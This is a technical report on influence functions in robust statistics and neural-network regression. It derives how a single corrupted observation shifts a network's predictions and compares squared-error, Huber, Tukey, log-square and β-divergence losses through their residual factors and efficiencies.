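# Influence functions for neural networks trained on contaminated data: how sensitive a prediction is to one corrupted observation

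## What is an influence function, and what counts as a corrupted observation?

An influence function measures how fast a fitted quantity changes when a single chosen point replaces a very small share of the data. The fitted quantity may be an average, the slope of a line, the weights of a neural network or one of the network's predictions. The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how estimates behave when the data depart slightly from the assumptions behind them. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated it as essentially the first derivative of an estimator. For neural networks, its main use here is to compare training losses, only some of which let one bad observation move a prediction without limit.

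### Training as the minimisation of an average loss

A neural network for regression is a function μ(x, θ) that predicts a response, such as the price of a house, from inputs x, such as its floor area and age. The weights θ are the adjustable numbers inside the function. The residual, y − μ(x, θ), is the recorded response y minus the prediction. A loss function turns each residual into a penalty, and training adjusts the weights to minimize the average penalty over the training set.

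The most common loss for regression is squared error, which gives the average

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ, θ))².

If the noise in the responses follows a normal distribution, minimising this average is the same as maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed data most probable. Ghosh and Jana (2026), in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, note that this standard training is statistically optimal on clean data but severely unstable under even a small amount of contamination. The instability comes from squaring the residuals. A residual of 10 adds 100 to the sum and a residual of 1,000 adds a million, so the minimising weights may fit one absurd response at the expense of many sensible ones. In classification the network returns a probability for each class, and the usual loss is large when the recorded class gets a low probability.

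The rest of this report relies mainly on the first and second derivatives of the loss. The first derivatives make up the gradient, which lists how quickly the loss rises when each weight increases slightly; a negative entry means that the loss falls. At the minimum of the average loss, the gradients of the individual examples are generally not zero, but they add up to zero. The second derivatives give the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights change. Arranged in a square table with one row and one column per weight, they form the curvature matrix, or Hessian. The lower the curvature in a given direction, the more slowly the average loss climbs as the weights move that way from the minimum, and the further a small push can move them.

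### What can be wrong with an observation

A training observation is a pair z = (x, y), and either the inputs x or the response y may be wrong. In regression, someone might type a house price of 300,000 as 3,000,000. In classification, an annotator might label a photograph of a cat as a dog. The inputs can also be wrong while the response is right, for instance if a floor area of 90 square metres is recorded as 900. A mistyped response can be any number, whereas a wrong label can only be one of the other classes, which matters a good deal when comparing losses.

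In *Variational Inference based on Robust Divergences*, Futami, Sato and Sugiyama (2017) distinguish outliers in the input from outliers in the output. They name spiky sensor noise and human error in crowd-annotated data sets as common causes of bad data.

A corrupted observation can look ordinary, and even an observation that looks unusual may not harm the model. The machine-learning textbook chapter *Influential Instances* distinguishes an outlier, which lies far from the other points, from an influential observation, whose removal considerably changes the fitted model. A newborn weighing 5 kg is an outlier in a data set of newborns, but its influence on the model also depends on the response recorded for it. If that response is close to what the model would have predicted without the baby, removing the baby changes the model little.

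An observation can count as corrupted even if nobody made a mistake. *Robust Statistical Methods* (Nagy, 2025) uses a data set of the surface temperature and light intensity of 47 stars in the direction of Cygnus. Forty-three belong to the main sequence and four are giants. An ellipse built from the mean and covariance of all 47 describes the shape of the data badly, but one built without the giants describes the main sequence well. The giants are real stars that don't follow the pattern of the rest. The mathematics is the same for a typing error and a giant star, so this report calls both corrupted.

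### The contaminated distribution and Hampel's derivative

Let G be the distribution of the data, and let Δ_z be the distribution that puts all its mass on the single point z. The contaminated distribution is

G_ε = (1 − ε)G + εΔ_z.

We can read this as drawing each observation from G with probability 1 − ε and recording z instead with probability ε. G may be the population that the statistician assumes or, as Futami and colleagues take it, the training set itself with weight 1/n on each observation.

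The contamination can also come from a whole distribution rather than a single point, and a very small share of it can change which estimator is better. Nagy illustrates this with an early twentieth-century dispute about how to estimate the spread of normal data. Fisher preferred the square root of the sample variance, while Eddington preferred a variant of the mean absolute deviation. On clean data, Fisher's estimator is about 12 per cent more efficient, where efficiency compares the two estimators' variances in large samples. If some observations come from a normal distribution with three times the spread, Fisher's advantage disappears once they make up 0.175 per cent of the data, or roughly 2 observations in 1,000. At 5 per cent, Eddington's estimator is about twice as efficient.

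A functional is a rule T that assigns to each data distribution the result of fitting to it. Examples are the mean, the median and the weights that minimise an average loss. T gives the ideal value when applied to the assumed population and the ordinary estimate when applied to the n observed points. This treatment ignores the order of the observations, which is harmless for independent draws from one distribution but rules out time series.

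The influence function of T at G is then

IF(z; T, G) = lim (ε → 0) [T(G_ε) − T(G)] / ε.

An influence function takes the contaminating point z as its input and returns a rate. Multiplying this rate by z's share of the data gives the approximate shift in the prediction. For example, if the influence of z on a prediction is 50 and z makes up one thousandth of the data, the prediction moves by about 0.05.

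### The mean and the median

If G has mean m, then G_ε has mean (1 − ε)m + εz = m + ε(z − m). Subtracting m and dividing by ε gives the influence of z on the mean, which is z − m. Its size grows in proportion to the distance between z and m, without limit.

The median m is the point with half the probability mass on either side. If we add a share ε of new mass far to the right, the median moves right until the two sides balance again. For small ε, it passes over about ε/2 of the original mass, which takes a distance of about ε / (2f(m)), where f(m) is the density of the data at the median. Dividing by ε gives an influence of 1 / (2f(m)) for any point above the median, however far away, and −1 / (2f(m)) for any point below it. For a standard normal distribution, these values are about 1.25 and −1.25.

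The values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 have mean 3 and median 3. Replacing the 5 with 500 raises the mean to 102 but leaves the median at 3. The influence function gives the change in the mean. The influence of 500 is 497, the influence of the 5 it replaces is 2, and each observation has a weight of 1/5, so the mean shifts by (497 − 2)/5 = 99. This calculation is exact because the mean changes in proportion to ε, but for most estimators it is only approximate.

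There is also a version of the influence function that needs no limit. Add one observation z to a sample of n, see how far the estimate moves, and multiply the movement by n + 1. As a function of z this is the sensitivity curve:

SC(z) = (n + 1) × [T(x₁, …, xₙ, z) − T(x₁, …, xₙ)].

Adding 500 to the original five numbers raises the mean from 3 to 85.83, and six times the difference is 497, the same as the influence. The median, taken as usual by averaging the two middle values, rises from 3 to 3.5, and six times that difference is 3. Any added value of 4 or more gives the same result for the median. Nagy expects the sensitivity curve to approach the influence function as the sample grows, under reasonable conditions. The curve is also practical because anyone who can refit the model can compute it.

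### Bounded, unbounded and redescending influence

The gross-error sensitivity of an estimator is the largest absolute value that its influence function takes over all contaminating points under consideration. It is infinite for the mean and 1.25 for the median of standard normal data. When it is finite, statisticians say the estimator has bounded influence, or is B-robust.

The gross-error sensitivity multiplied by ε is roughly the worst shift that contamination of share ε can cause. For the normal median with one per cent contamination, this approximation gives 0.0125, and the true worst shift is 0.0127. Nagy warns that the approximation needs extra conditions, and that some estimators are robust by one of these two measures but not the other.

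A distant point can still do some harm when its influence is bounded. For example, a point a million units above the median has the same influence on it as a point just above it. An estimator is redescending if a point's influence falls back towards zero as the point moves far away. One way to achieve this is to multiply each observation's gradient by a power of the probability density that the fitted model gives to that observation. The β-loss, which Futami and colleagues and Ghosh and Jana both build on, does this with the power β. At β = 0, every observation has full weight and the method is ordinary maximum likelihood.

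This kind of protection usually makes an estimator less accurate on clean data, and the influence function can be used to calculate the loss. In large samples, the error of a well-behaved estimator is approximately the average of the observations' influences, so its variance is about the average squared influence divided by the sample size n. For standard normal data, the variance is 1/n for the mean and about 1.57/n for the median, so the median needs about 57 per cent more observations to be equally accurate. Contamination can reverse this advantage. In Nagy's example, the contaminating observations come from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation, and the median becomes more efficient than the mean once they make up about 10 per cent of the data.

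Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, describe Hampel's programme as finding the most efficient estimator among those with bounded influence. They say its main limit is that whole classes of estimators share the same influence function but differ strikingly in how much contamination they withstand. The influence function is a derivative at ε = 0, so it describes only the effect of very small amounts of contamination. Robust statistics therefore also uses the breakdown point, the smallest share of contamination that can move an estimate arbitrarily far.

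### The formula for anything that minimises an average loss

The mean minimises average squared error, and the median minimises average absolute error. Training a neural network also aims to minimise an average loss, but over far more parameters. The same derivation gives the influence function for all three.

Write ℓ(z, θ) for the loss of observation z at weights θ, and θ(ε) for the weights that minimise the average loss under the contaminated distribution. At a minimum the average gradient is zero, so

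(1 − ε) E_G[∇ℓ(Z, θ(ε))] + ε ∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0,

where E_G is the average over the clean data and ∇ stands for the gradient in the weights. This has to hold for every small ε, so one can differentiate it with respect to ε and then set ε = 0. Three terms remain:

−E_G[∇ℓ(Z, θ)] + H θ′(0) + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0.

Here H is the curvature matrix of the average loss on the clean data, and θ′(0) is the rate at which the weights move. The leading term is zero, because θ minimises the clean average. What is left gives

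influence of z on the weights = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The gradient at z measures how strongly the contaminating point pushes on the weights, and multiplying it by the negative inverse of the curvature matrix gives the resulting change in the weights. With a single weight, a gradient of 5 and a curvature of 10 give an influence of −0.5, while the same gradient with a curvature of 0.1 gives −50. An observation can therefore have a large influence because its own gradient is large, or because the rest of the data constrain the weights only weakly in the direction of that gradient.

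*Influential Instances* defines the contamination slightly differently, adding weight ε to the loss of z and leaving the weights of the other observations unchanged. The resulting formula is identical, because the average gradient of the other observations is zero at the minimum, so scaling it by 1 − ε has no first-order effect.

The earlier results are special cases of this formula. For the loss ½(z − θ)², the gradient is −(z − θ) and the curvature is 1, so the influence is z − θ, as before. For absolute error, the gradient is −1 when z is above θ and +1 when it is below. Its magnitude never exceeds 1, which is why the median has bounded influence. When H is fixed and invertible, the influence is bounded exactly when the gradient of the loss at the contaminating point is bounded.

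The derivation relies on conditions that Nagy calls mild for classical estimators, one of which is that the minimum is unique. In Nagy's counterexample, half of the distribution's mass is spread evenly over the interval from −2 to −1 and the other half over the interval from 1 to 2, so every value between −1 and 1 is a median. Adding a tiny share ε of contamination at 10 leaves a single median just above 1, while adding it at −10 leaves one just below −1. The estimate jumps however small ε is, so the derivative does not exist.

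The average loss must also have second derivatives at its minimum. Absolute error has a kink at zero, but the formula still applies when the data have a continuous distribution, because averaging over that distribution smooths out the kinks. The curvature is then 2f(m), which gives the median's influence of 1 / (2f(m)) again. Averaging over a finite training set leaves the kinks in place. For the numbers 1 to 5, the average absolute error is made up of straight segments with a corner at the median, so the formula has no curvature to divide by. The sensitivity curve can still be computed.

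Finally, the curvature matrix H has to be invertible. If two weights a and b enter a model only through their sum, raising a and lowering b by the same amount changes neither the predictions nor the loss. The loss is therefore flat in that direction and H has no inverse, even though the data may still determine a + b. Neural networks have a related ambiguity, because swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Ghosh and Jana therefore assume that the data identify the weights only up to such symmetries.

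## How is an influence function defined for a trained neural network?

A neural network has no single best set of weights, because its symmetries allow different weights to give the same predictions. This makes the derivative of the weights awkward to define, while the derivative of the predictions is easier. Ghosh and Jana derive influence functions for both. Most of the difficulty is in getting from the weights to the predictions, since the data usually determine the predictions but may not fully determine the weights.

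### The target of training

Suppose the responses follow the model y = μ(x, θ) + noise, where the noise has mean zero, standard deviation σ and a density of known shape f. Ghosh and Jana require the logarithm of f to be concave, which allows normal, logistic and Laplace noise but excludes heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy.

They keep the inputs x₁, …, xₙ fixed at their observed values and give the response at each xⱼ its own distribution Gⱼ. With house prices, for example, the floor areas stay as recorded, and each price is a draw from the distribution of prices that a house with that floor area could have fetched. The data distribution G is the average of n distributions, one per input. The population loss averages the training loss over the noise in each response and over the n inputs. The functional T maps G to the weights and noise level σ that minimise this loss. The network's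 target prediction at an input x is μ(x, T(G)).

The sample version of the influence function starts from one trained network and its actual training set. Ghosh and Jana avoid it because researchers who apply it to deep networks have not agreed on how to interpret it. The population version leaves out the optimiser, the starting weights and the noise in one data set. It depends on the loss, the architecture and the inputs, which makes it suitable for comparing losses. However, T(G) is an ideal minimiser under a distribution that nobody observes. Ghosh and Jana's convergence theorem guarantees only that the training algorithm approaches points where the gradient vanishes, which need not be the minimum.

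The definition also requires that all minimizers of the population loss give the same predictions. Ghosh and Jana state a theorem about this, but its wording is too strong, because it says that any two weight settings with the same population loss define the same function. A straight line through the origin with true slope 0 and symmetric noise is a counterexample, since slopes of 1 and −1 have the same loss. The influence function needs only the minimizers to agree, and they do at the training inputs when the model is correct, because the β-loss measures a divergence between the true and fitted response distributions that is zero only when the two coincide. At other inputs, uniqueness depends on how the network connects its predictions at different inputs.

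### Two ways to corrupt a response

Now put a corrupted response t at the input xᵢ. One way is to contaminate the joint distribution G as before, which takes a share ε of the mass from all n inputs and places it at the single point (t, xᵢ). Another way is to contaminate the response distribution at xᵢ alone,

Gᵢ,ε = (1 − ε)Gᵢ + εΔ_t,

and leave the other n − 1 distributions as they are. Since Gᵢ makes up only 1/n of the data, this second recipe moves a mass of ε/n. When the model is correct, the resulting influence function is smaller by exactly a factor of n. When the model is wrong, the two also differ by a term that does not depend on t.

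Ghosh and Basu (2014), in *Robust Estimation in Generalised Linear Models*, contaminated a single response distribution with the inputs held fixed, and their influence function contains the factor 1/n. Ghosh and Jana's general formula also contains 1/n, so it matches contamination of the i-th response, although the definition they display reads like contamination of the joint distribution. Ghosh and Jana's formulas for weights and predictions follow the same convention, in which ε is the probability that the response at xᵢ is corrupted and ε = 1 makes corruption certain.

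For a fixed n, the choice between single-response and joint contamination can't turn a bounded influence into an unbounded one, but it does change the influence's size. As the data set grows, the influence of a single-response contamination typically shrinks like 1/n, while that of a joint contamination approaches a fixed size, so gross-error sensitivities computed in these two ways are not comparable.

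### How the weights move

The derivation is easiest to follow for squared error. Write gⱼ for the gradient of the network's output in the weights at input xⱼ, and mⱼ for the mean response there. With contamination of the i-th response, the minimising weights θ(ε) satisfy

Σⱼ (mⱼ − μ(xⱼ, θ(ε))) gⱼ + ε(t − mᵢ) gᵢ = 0,

where the gradients are those at θ(ε). Differentiate in ε and set ε = 0. If the model is correct, mⱼ equals μ(xⱼ, θ) at every input, and what remains is

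A θ′(0) = (t − μ(xᵢ, θ)) gᵢ, with A = Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ.

The matrix A has one row and one column per weight and uses only first derivatives of the network. For half the squared error, A/n is exactly the curvature matrix of the population loss.

In general, the curvature matrix has a second term, because differentiating a squared residual twice gives gⱼgⱼᵀ minus the residual times the second derivatives of the network at xⱼ. Under a correct model, the residuals average to zero at each input, so the second term also averages to zero, however nonlinear the network is in its weights. This simplification fails if the network cannot fit the mean responses.

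Misfit can make a network either more or less sensitive, and a model with a single weight, μ = e^(θx), illustrates the size of the effect. With inputs 1 and 2 and mean responses of 1 and 1, the weight θ = 0 fits perfectly, and the curvature summed over the two inputs is 1² + 2² = 5. With mean responses of 0 and 1.5, the best weight is still θ = 0, but the predictions are too high by 1 and too low by 0.5. The second derivatives of the predictions reduce the summed curvature to 4, so a small additional error in a response moves the weight a quarter further than the simple formula implies. With mean responses of 3 and 0, the best weight is again 0, but the curvature is 7, so the formula overstates the movement.

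Other losses replace the residual t − μ(xᵢ, θ) with a function of it. Let u be the derivative of log f, known as the score. For the β-loss with a symmetric noise density, Ghosh and Jana obtain

A θ′(0) = R(t) gᵢ, where R(t) = −(σ/C) · ψ((t − μ(xᵢ, θ))/σ).

Here ψ(s) = u(s)f(s)^β is the push that a response s standard deviations from the fit exerts on the weights, and C = ∫u(s)²f(s)^(1+β) ds measures the average curvature of the loss. For normal noise and β = 0, u(s) = −s and C = 1, which recovers R(t) = t − μ(xᵢ, θ). The second derivatives of the network drop out here too, because ψ averages to zero under a correct model. Its average is ∫f′(s)f(s)^β ds, which equals the change in f^(1+β)/(1+β) from s = −∞ to s = ∞, and f is zero at both ends.

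The method estimates σ at the same time as the weights. With asymmetric noise, a corrupted response could move the estimate of σ and thereby move the weights, but symmetric noise prevents this to first order. The estimate of σ has its own influence function. For squared error with normal noise, a response s standard deviations from the fit raises the estimate at the rate σ(s² − 1)/(2n), so a distant response distorts the estimated noise level faster than it distorts the fit.

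### The directions that the data leave open

If A has an inverse, multiplying by it gives the influence on the weights. A has no inverse when the network has more weights than observations, because A is a sum of n rank-one terms and so has rank at most n. In one simulation, Ghosh and Jana trained a network with 10,351 weights on 800 observations, so A has zero curvature along at least 9,551 independent directions in the space of weights.

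The general solution is

influence on the weights = R(t) A⁺gᵢ + v.

A⁺ is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which inverts A within the directions that the training gradients span and returns zero in all others. The vector v can be anything orthogonal to every training gradient. Moving the weights along v changes no prediction at a training input to first order, so the loss does not determine v. Setting v = 0 is a convenient convention that gives the shortest solution.

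Sometimes v reflects a symmetry, as when one layer's weights can double while the next layer's halve without changing the function. In other cases the training inputs don't fully determine the function, and moving along v changes predictions on other inputs. Only the predictions distinguish the two cases, because the formula for the weights looks the same in both.

### Prediction influence as a product of two factors

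Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output at an input x, which may or may not belong to the training set. By the chain rule, the prediction influence is g(x)ᵀ times the influence on the weights:

influence on the prediction at x = R(t) · h(x, xᵢ) + g(x)ᵀv, where h(x, xᵢ) = g(x)ᵀA⁺gᵢ.

If g(x) is a weighted sum of the training gradients, then v is orthogonal to it, so g(x)ᵀv is zero and the undetermined term vanishes. Ghosh and Jana call an input x admissible when g(x) has this form. The prediction influence is unique at every admissible input, even when the influence on the weights is not. Every training input is admissible because its gradient is one of the training gradients.

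The remaining expression is the product of a residual factor R(t) and a leverage factor h(x, xᵢ). The residual factor depends on the corrupted response t and the loss, and is the same for every prediction. The leverage factor depends on the inputs and the network's gradients, but not on t.

When the model is correct, the leverage factor does not depend on the loss either, because every value of β has the true function as its target and the gradients are taken at the same fit. For a given t, switching between these losses therefore rescales the prediction influence by the same ratio at every admissible input. One can compare the losses through their residual factors, each a function of a single residual, without recomputing anything about the network. This factor grows without limit for squared error but stays bounded for the β-loss with β > 0. When the model is incorrect, different losses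 generally have different targets, so the influence no longer separates in this way.

### A network with two weights: μ = θ₁θ₂x

The smallest network in which an observation's influence on the weights is ambiguous has one input, one hidden unit without an activation function, and one output. Its prediction, μ = θ₁θ₂x, depends on the weights only through their product, so the network can fit the same lines through the origin as a regression with a single slope.

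Take the inputs 1, 2 and 3 and the true weights θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2, which give mean responses of 2, 4 and 6. The gradient at x is (θ₂x, θ₁x) = (2x, x). Now corrupt the response at x = 3 so that it comes out 10 too high, at 16. With squared error the residual factor is 10, the gradient at x = 3 is (6, 3), and the equation for the two rates of change a and b becomes

56a + 28b = 60,
28a + 14b = 30.

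The upper line is twice the lower one, so the data give only one condition, 2a + b = 30/14 ≈ 2.14. All of the movement could be in θ₁ (a = 1.07, b = 0) or in θ₂ (a = 0, b = 2.14). The pseudo-inverse picks the shortest solution, a = 0.86 and b = 0.43, but that solution is no more correct than the others.

The prediction at x = 1 has the gradient (2, 1), so it moves at the rate 2a + b, which is 2.14 for every one of these solutions. In general, the pseudo-inverse gives the leverage factor

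h(x, xᵢ) = x · xᵢ / 14,

where 14 is 1² + 2² + 3². The weights have cancelled, and this is the leverage of ordinary linear regression through the origin. At x = 1 it is 3/14, and 10 · 3/14 ≈ 2.14 again.

Refitting confirms the figure. The least-squares slope for responses of 2, 4 and 16 is (1·2 + 2·4 + 3·16)/14 = 58/14 ≈ 4.14, up from 2. The agreement is exact because least-squares predictions are linear in the responses when the model is a line. Joint contamination gives the same change, because the influence is three times as large, about 6.43, but is multiplied by the corrupted observation's one-third share of the data.

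Taking the whole step at once can give inaccurate results when it is applied to the weights. Adding the shortest solution to the original weights gives 1.86 · 2.43 ≈ 4.51, which overshoots the correct slope because the product of the two changes is no longer negligible. Putting the whole change into θ₁ gives 2.07 · 2 ≈ 4.14, which is exact. The two steps are equally valid to first order but yield different networks, which is a good reason to state results for predictions rather than weights.

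This network falls outside the assumptions of Ghosh and Jana, who allow compensating rescalings between adjacent layers but exclude deep linear networks with continuous symmetries. Doubling θ₁ and halving θ₂ belongs to a continuous family of such rescalings. The calculation does not need their theorem, because the slope θ₁θ₂ has a unique least-squares value even though the individual weights do not. Their distinction is unclear, however, because they intend to cover networks with the common activation function max(0, z), which have the same continuous rescaling symmetry in every hidden unit.

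### What leverage looks like in a nonlinear network

Gradients play the same role in a network as inputs do in linear regression. The leverage factors for all pairs of training inputs form an n × n matrix, which is the "hat matrix" of a linear regression on the gradients. Its diagonal entries, which give the effect of each response on its own prediction, lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the rank of A. In the example above, they are 1/14, 4/14 and 9/14, which add up to 1 because the data determine a single direction.

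If the network has at least as many weights as there are observations and the training gradients are linearly independent, the table is the identity matrix. A corrupted response then moves the prediction at its own input by the full residual factor and leaves the predictions at all other training inputs unchanged, at least to first order. With squared error, the network fits the corrupted response. This does not make an unbounded residual factor less harmful, because predictions at new inputs near the corrupted one can also move.

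In a small nonlinear network the effect can also stay local. Ghosh and Jana plot influence functions for a network with one hidden unit and four weights,

μ(x) = 2 + 1.5 / (1 + e^(−(1 + x))),

trained on 50 equally spaced inputs from −10 to 20. The function is an S-shaped step that rises from a plateau at 2 to a plateau at 3.5, with most of the rise near x = −1. All four directions are determined, so A has an ordinary inverse. Putting these values into the leverage factor shows that corrupting the response at the second input, on the far left, moves the left plateau by about 0.11 times the residual factor. The right plateau moves the opposite way by about 0.004 times the residual factor. A corrupted response at the 49th input, on the far right, moves the right plateau by only about 0.035 times the residual factor, since many more of the training inputs lie on that side and hold it in place.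 A straight line fitted to the same inputs would behave quite differently, because there a response at one end tilts the whole line.

### Inputs that the training data do not reach

When g(x) lies outside the span of the training gradients, the term g(x)ᵀv need not vanish. Consider the network

μ = θ₁ max(0, x) + θ₂ max(0, x − 5)

with training inputs 1, 2 and 3. The second unit is inactive at all three, so every training gradient has the form (x, 0), and the data say nothing about θ₂. At x = 6 the gradient is (6, 1), which no combination of the training gradients can produce. The pseudo-inverse leaves θ₂ fixed and gives x = 6 a leverage of 6xᵢ/14, but any other movement of θ₂ would fit the data equally well and would shift the prediction.

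Ghosh and Jana state that at inadmissible inputs the influence function equals the usual product plus a possibly non-unique scalar that does not depend on t, and that influence is bounded at every input when β > 0. But the equation for the weights can be solved with a different v for each value of t, in which case the scalar could grow with t. Bounded influence at inadmissible inputs therefore depends on choosing the solutions consistently across values of t, for example by using the pseudo-inverse with v = 0. At admissible inputs there is no such choice to make.

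Training often adds a penalty on the size of the weights, which can make the minimiser unique. In *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, Sun and Valaee (2026) replace the network with its linear approximation around a reference set of weights and penalise the squared distance from that reference. If the loss is convex, the penalised problem has a unique minimiser. In directions the data don't constrain, the penalty determines the solution, which therefore depends on the reference weights.

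Their paper also shows how to compute the predictions without inverting a matrix that has a row and column for every network parameter. Both the change in output and the leverage factor depend on the gradients only through their inner products g(x)ᵀg(x′), which form the neural tangent kernel. If K is the n × n table of inner products between training gradients, and k(x) is the row of inner products between g(x) and those gradients, then h(x, xᵢ) is the i-th entry of k(x)K⁺. For μ = θ₁θ₂x, this again gives h(x, xᵢ) = x · xᵢ/14.

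The size of K depends on the number of observations and outputs, not on the number of weights. With 10,000 observations, K has 10,000 rows for one output and 10 million for 1,000 outputs, so the saving applies to large networks trained on modest data sets. Sun and Valaee restrict their method to what they call linearizable models, whose linear approximations stay accurate throughout training. The kernel formula for h doesn't need this condition, because a derivative at ε = 0 involves only the linear approximation at the fitted weights.

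### ReLU networks as limits of smooth ones

The derivation so far requires two derivatives of the network in its weights. Many networks use the ReLU activation, max(0, z), which has a kink at z = 0. Ghosh and Jana deal with it by replacing ReLU with the smooth function

(1/m) log(1 + e^(mz)),

a version of the "softplus" activation. It lies above max(0, z) everywhere, and the gap is widest at the kink, where it equals (log 2)/m, or about 0.007 for m = 100. For each m the network is smooth and the earlier formulas apply. The paper then defines the influence function of the ReLU network as the limit of the smooth networks' influence functions as m grows, whenever that limit exists.

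In the resulting theorem, the prediction influence at an admissible input is still a residual factor times a leverage factor, but with a generalised gradient in place of the ordinary one. Away from the kink, the generalised derivative of ReLU is the ordinary derivative, 0 on the left and 1 on the right. At the kink, the theorem holds for any value in between, and softplus gives ½. Ghosh and Jana handle noise densities with a kink similarly, by blending the density with a very narrow normal distribution. This covers the Laplace density, for which maximum likelihood minimises absolute error.

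The limit requires the smooth networks to approach the ReLU network uniformly over all permitted weights. Each layer multiplies the difference passed on from the previous layer by its own weights, so those weights must be bounded. The lemma that the smooth networks' minimisers converge to the ReLU network's minimiser therefore assumes a compact parameter space. An influence function also requires the derivatives of the minimisers to converge, which does not follow from the convergence of the minimisers themselves. The paper assumes this with the words "whenever these limits exist", and its appendix proves the lemma but contains no separate proof of the theorem.

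The calculation can go wrong when a training input sits exactly on a kink. Consider a network with one weight, μ = max(0, x + b), where the true value of b is 0 and the training inputs are 0, 1 and 2. If we use softplus's derivative at the kink, the derivatives with respect to b at the three inputs are ½, 1 and 1, so A, the sum of their squares, is 2.25. A corrupted response at x = 1 then has a leverage of 1/2.25 ≈ 0.44 on the prediction at x = 2.

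Minimising the population squared error directly gives a different result. If the response at x = 1 is too high by r, b rises, the unit is active at all three inputs, and the prediction at x = 2 rises at the rate r/3. If the response is too low by r, b falls and the unit switches off at x = 0, so only the other two inputs constrain b and the prediction falls at the rate r/2. Because these rates differ, there is no single derivative, and 0.44 matches neither rate. Choosing 1 as the value at the kink would give r/3, and choosing 0 would give r/2.

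This barely affects the comparison of losses, since any choice at the kink gives a finite leverage here and does not change the residual factor. A training input also lands exactly on a kink only by coincidence. If the smallest input were 0.01 instead of 0, the leverage would be 1/3 in both directions, but only while b stayed above −0.01.

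## How do regression losses compare when one response is corrupted?

With squared error, a response ten times as far from the fit moves a prediction ten times as much. Other losses weaken or reverse this relationship. When the model is correct, all the losses have the same leverage factor, so only their residual factors differ. The residual factor depends only on s, the distance of the corrupted response from the fit in standard deviations of the noise.

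Write ρ(s) for the loss and ψ(s) for its derivative, which has the opposite sign to the ψ used earlier for the β-loss. The residual factor is then

R = σ · ψ(s) / E[ψ′(Z)],

where Z is clean noise with standard deviation 1. The numerator is the push that the corrupted response exerts on the fit. The denominator is the average curvature of the loss over the clean noise, which measures how firmly the other responses hold the fit in place. Multiplying a loss by a constant changes both equally, so it has no effect on R. The noise is normal and σ is known until stated otherwise, and all values of R below are in units of σ.

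### Six losses and their derivatives

Squared error, ½s², has ψ(s) = s and an average curvature of 1, so its residual factor is simply s.

Absolute error, |s|, has ψ(s) = 1 for positive residuals and −1 for negative ones. Averaging over the noise smooths out the kink at zero, as it did for the median, and gives a curvature of 0.80. The residual factor is therefore 1/0.80 = 1.25 at any distance.

Huber's loss is quadratic near the fit and linear further out:

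ρ(s) = ½s² for |s| ≤ c, and c|s| − ½c² beyond.

For the Huber loss, ψ equals s up to the cutoff c and stays at c beyond it. The average curvature is the probability that clean noise falls within the cutoff, which is 0.82 for the usual choice c = 1.345.

Tukey's loss flattens out completely:

ρ(s) = (c²/6) · [1 − (1 − s²/c²)³] for |s| ≤ c, and c²/6 beyond.

For Tukey's biweight loss, ψ(s) = s(1 − s²/c²)² when |s| ≤ c and zero otherwise. With the usual c = 4.685, |ψ| is largest for residuals of about 2.1 standard deviations, and the average curvature of the loss is 0.76.

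Liano (1996), in *Robust error measure for supervised neural network learning with outliers*, used influence functions and maximum likelihood to study how outliers affect a trained network, and proposed a log-square loss:

ρ(s) = log(1 + ½s²), with ψ(s) = s / (1 + ½s²).

The push is largest at s = √2 and then falls roughly as 2/s, without reaching zero. The average curvature is 0.48.

The β-loss for normal noise, leaving out constants that don't affect the fit, is

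ρ(s) = (1 − e^(−βs²/2)) / β, with ψ(s) = s · e^(−βs²/2).

As β approaches 0, this becomes ½s². The average curvature is (1 + β)^(−3/2), which gives the residual factor

R(s) = (1 + β)^(3/2) · s · e^(−βs²/2).

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning by Minimum γ-Divergence Estimation* gives an influence formula for the mean under a related divergence. In one dimension, the formula reduces to the same expression with γ in place of β.

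### Residual factors at 1, 3 and 10 standard deviations

The values in this table are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from published results. The gross-error sensitivity of a prediction is σ times the size of the leverage factor times the largest value of the residual factor. Efficiency is the large-sample variance under squared error divided by that under the loss in question, both on clean data.

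| Loss | s = 1 | s = 3 | s = 10 | Largest value | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 3.00 | 10.00 | no limit | 100% |
| Absolute error | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 64% |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 95% |
| Tukey, c = 4.685 | 1.20 | 1.38 | 0 | 1.77 | 95% |
| Log-square | 1.38 | 1.13 | 0.40 | 1.46 | 86% |
| β-loss, β = 0.1 | 1.10 | 2.21 | 0.08 | 2.21 | 99% |
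| β-loss, β = 0.3 | 1.28 | 1.15 | about 0 | 1.64 | 92% |
| β-loss, β = 0.5 | 1.43 | 0.58 | about 0 | 1.58 | 84% |
| β-loss, β = 1 | 1.72 | 0.09 | about 0 | 1.72 | 65% |

Suppose that house prices vary around the fit with a standard deviation of 20,000, and that one house has a leverage of 0.05 on the prediction for another. If the first house's price is recorded 200,000 too high, then s = 10, and to first order the prediction rises by 10,000 under squared error, by about 1,640 under Huber's loss, and not at all under Tukey's. If the price is only 60,000 too high, the losses differ much less. The prediction then rises by 3,000 under squared error, 2,210 under the β-loss with β = 0.1, 1,640 under Huber's loss and 1,380 under Tukey's.

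The ranking therefore depends on the kind of error one expects. The β-loss with β = 0.1 almost eliminates the influence of a gross typing error but gives little protection against a response 3 standard deviations off. Absolute error has the lowest worst case in the table, but a response only a tenth of a standard deviation from the fit has a residual factor of 1.25, compared with 0.1 under squared error.

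### Reducing one response's influence raises another's

At s = 1, every loss in the table except squared error has a residual factor above 1. This is unavoidable. For normal noise, integration by parts gives E[ψ′(Z)] = E[Zψ(Z)], so the residual factor of any of these losses satisfies

E[Z · R(Z)] = 1.

The average of residual times influence is fixed, so a loss that reduces the influence of distant responses must increase the influence of nearer ones. This is why the β-loss with β = 1 gives a response one standard deviation away 72 per cent more influence than squared error does.

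When the noise is normal, the same identity sets a lower limit on the worst case for any loss. If R never exceeds M in size, then E[Z · R(Z)] is at most M times 0.80, the average of |Z|. So M is at least 1/0.80 ≈ 1.25, and absolute error reaches this limit.

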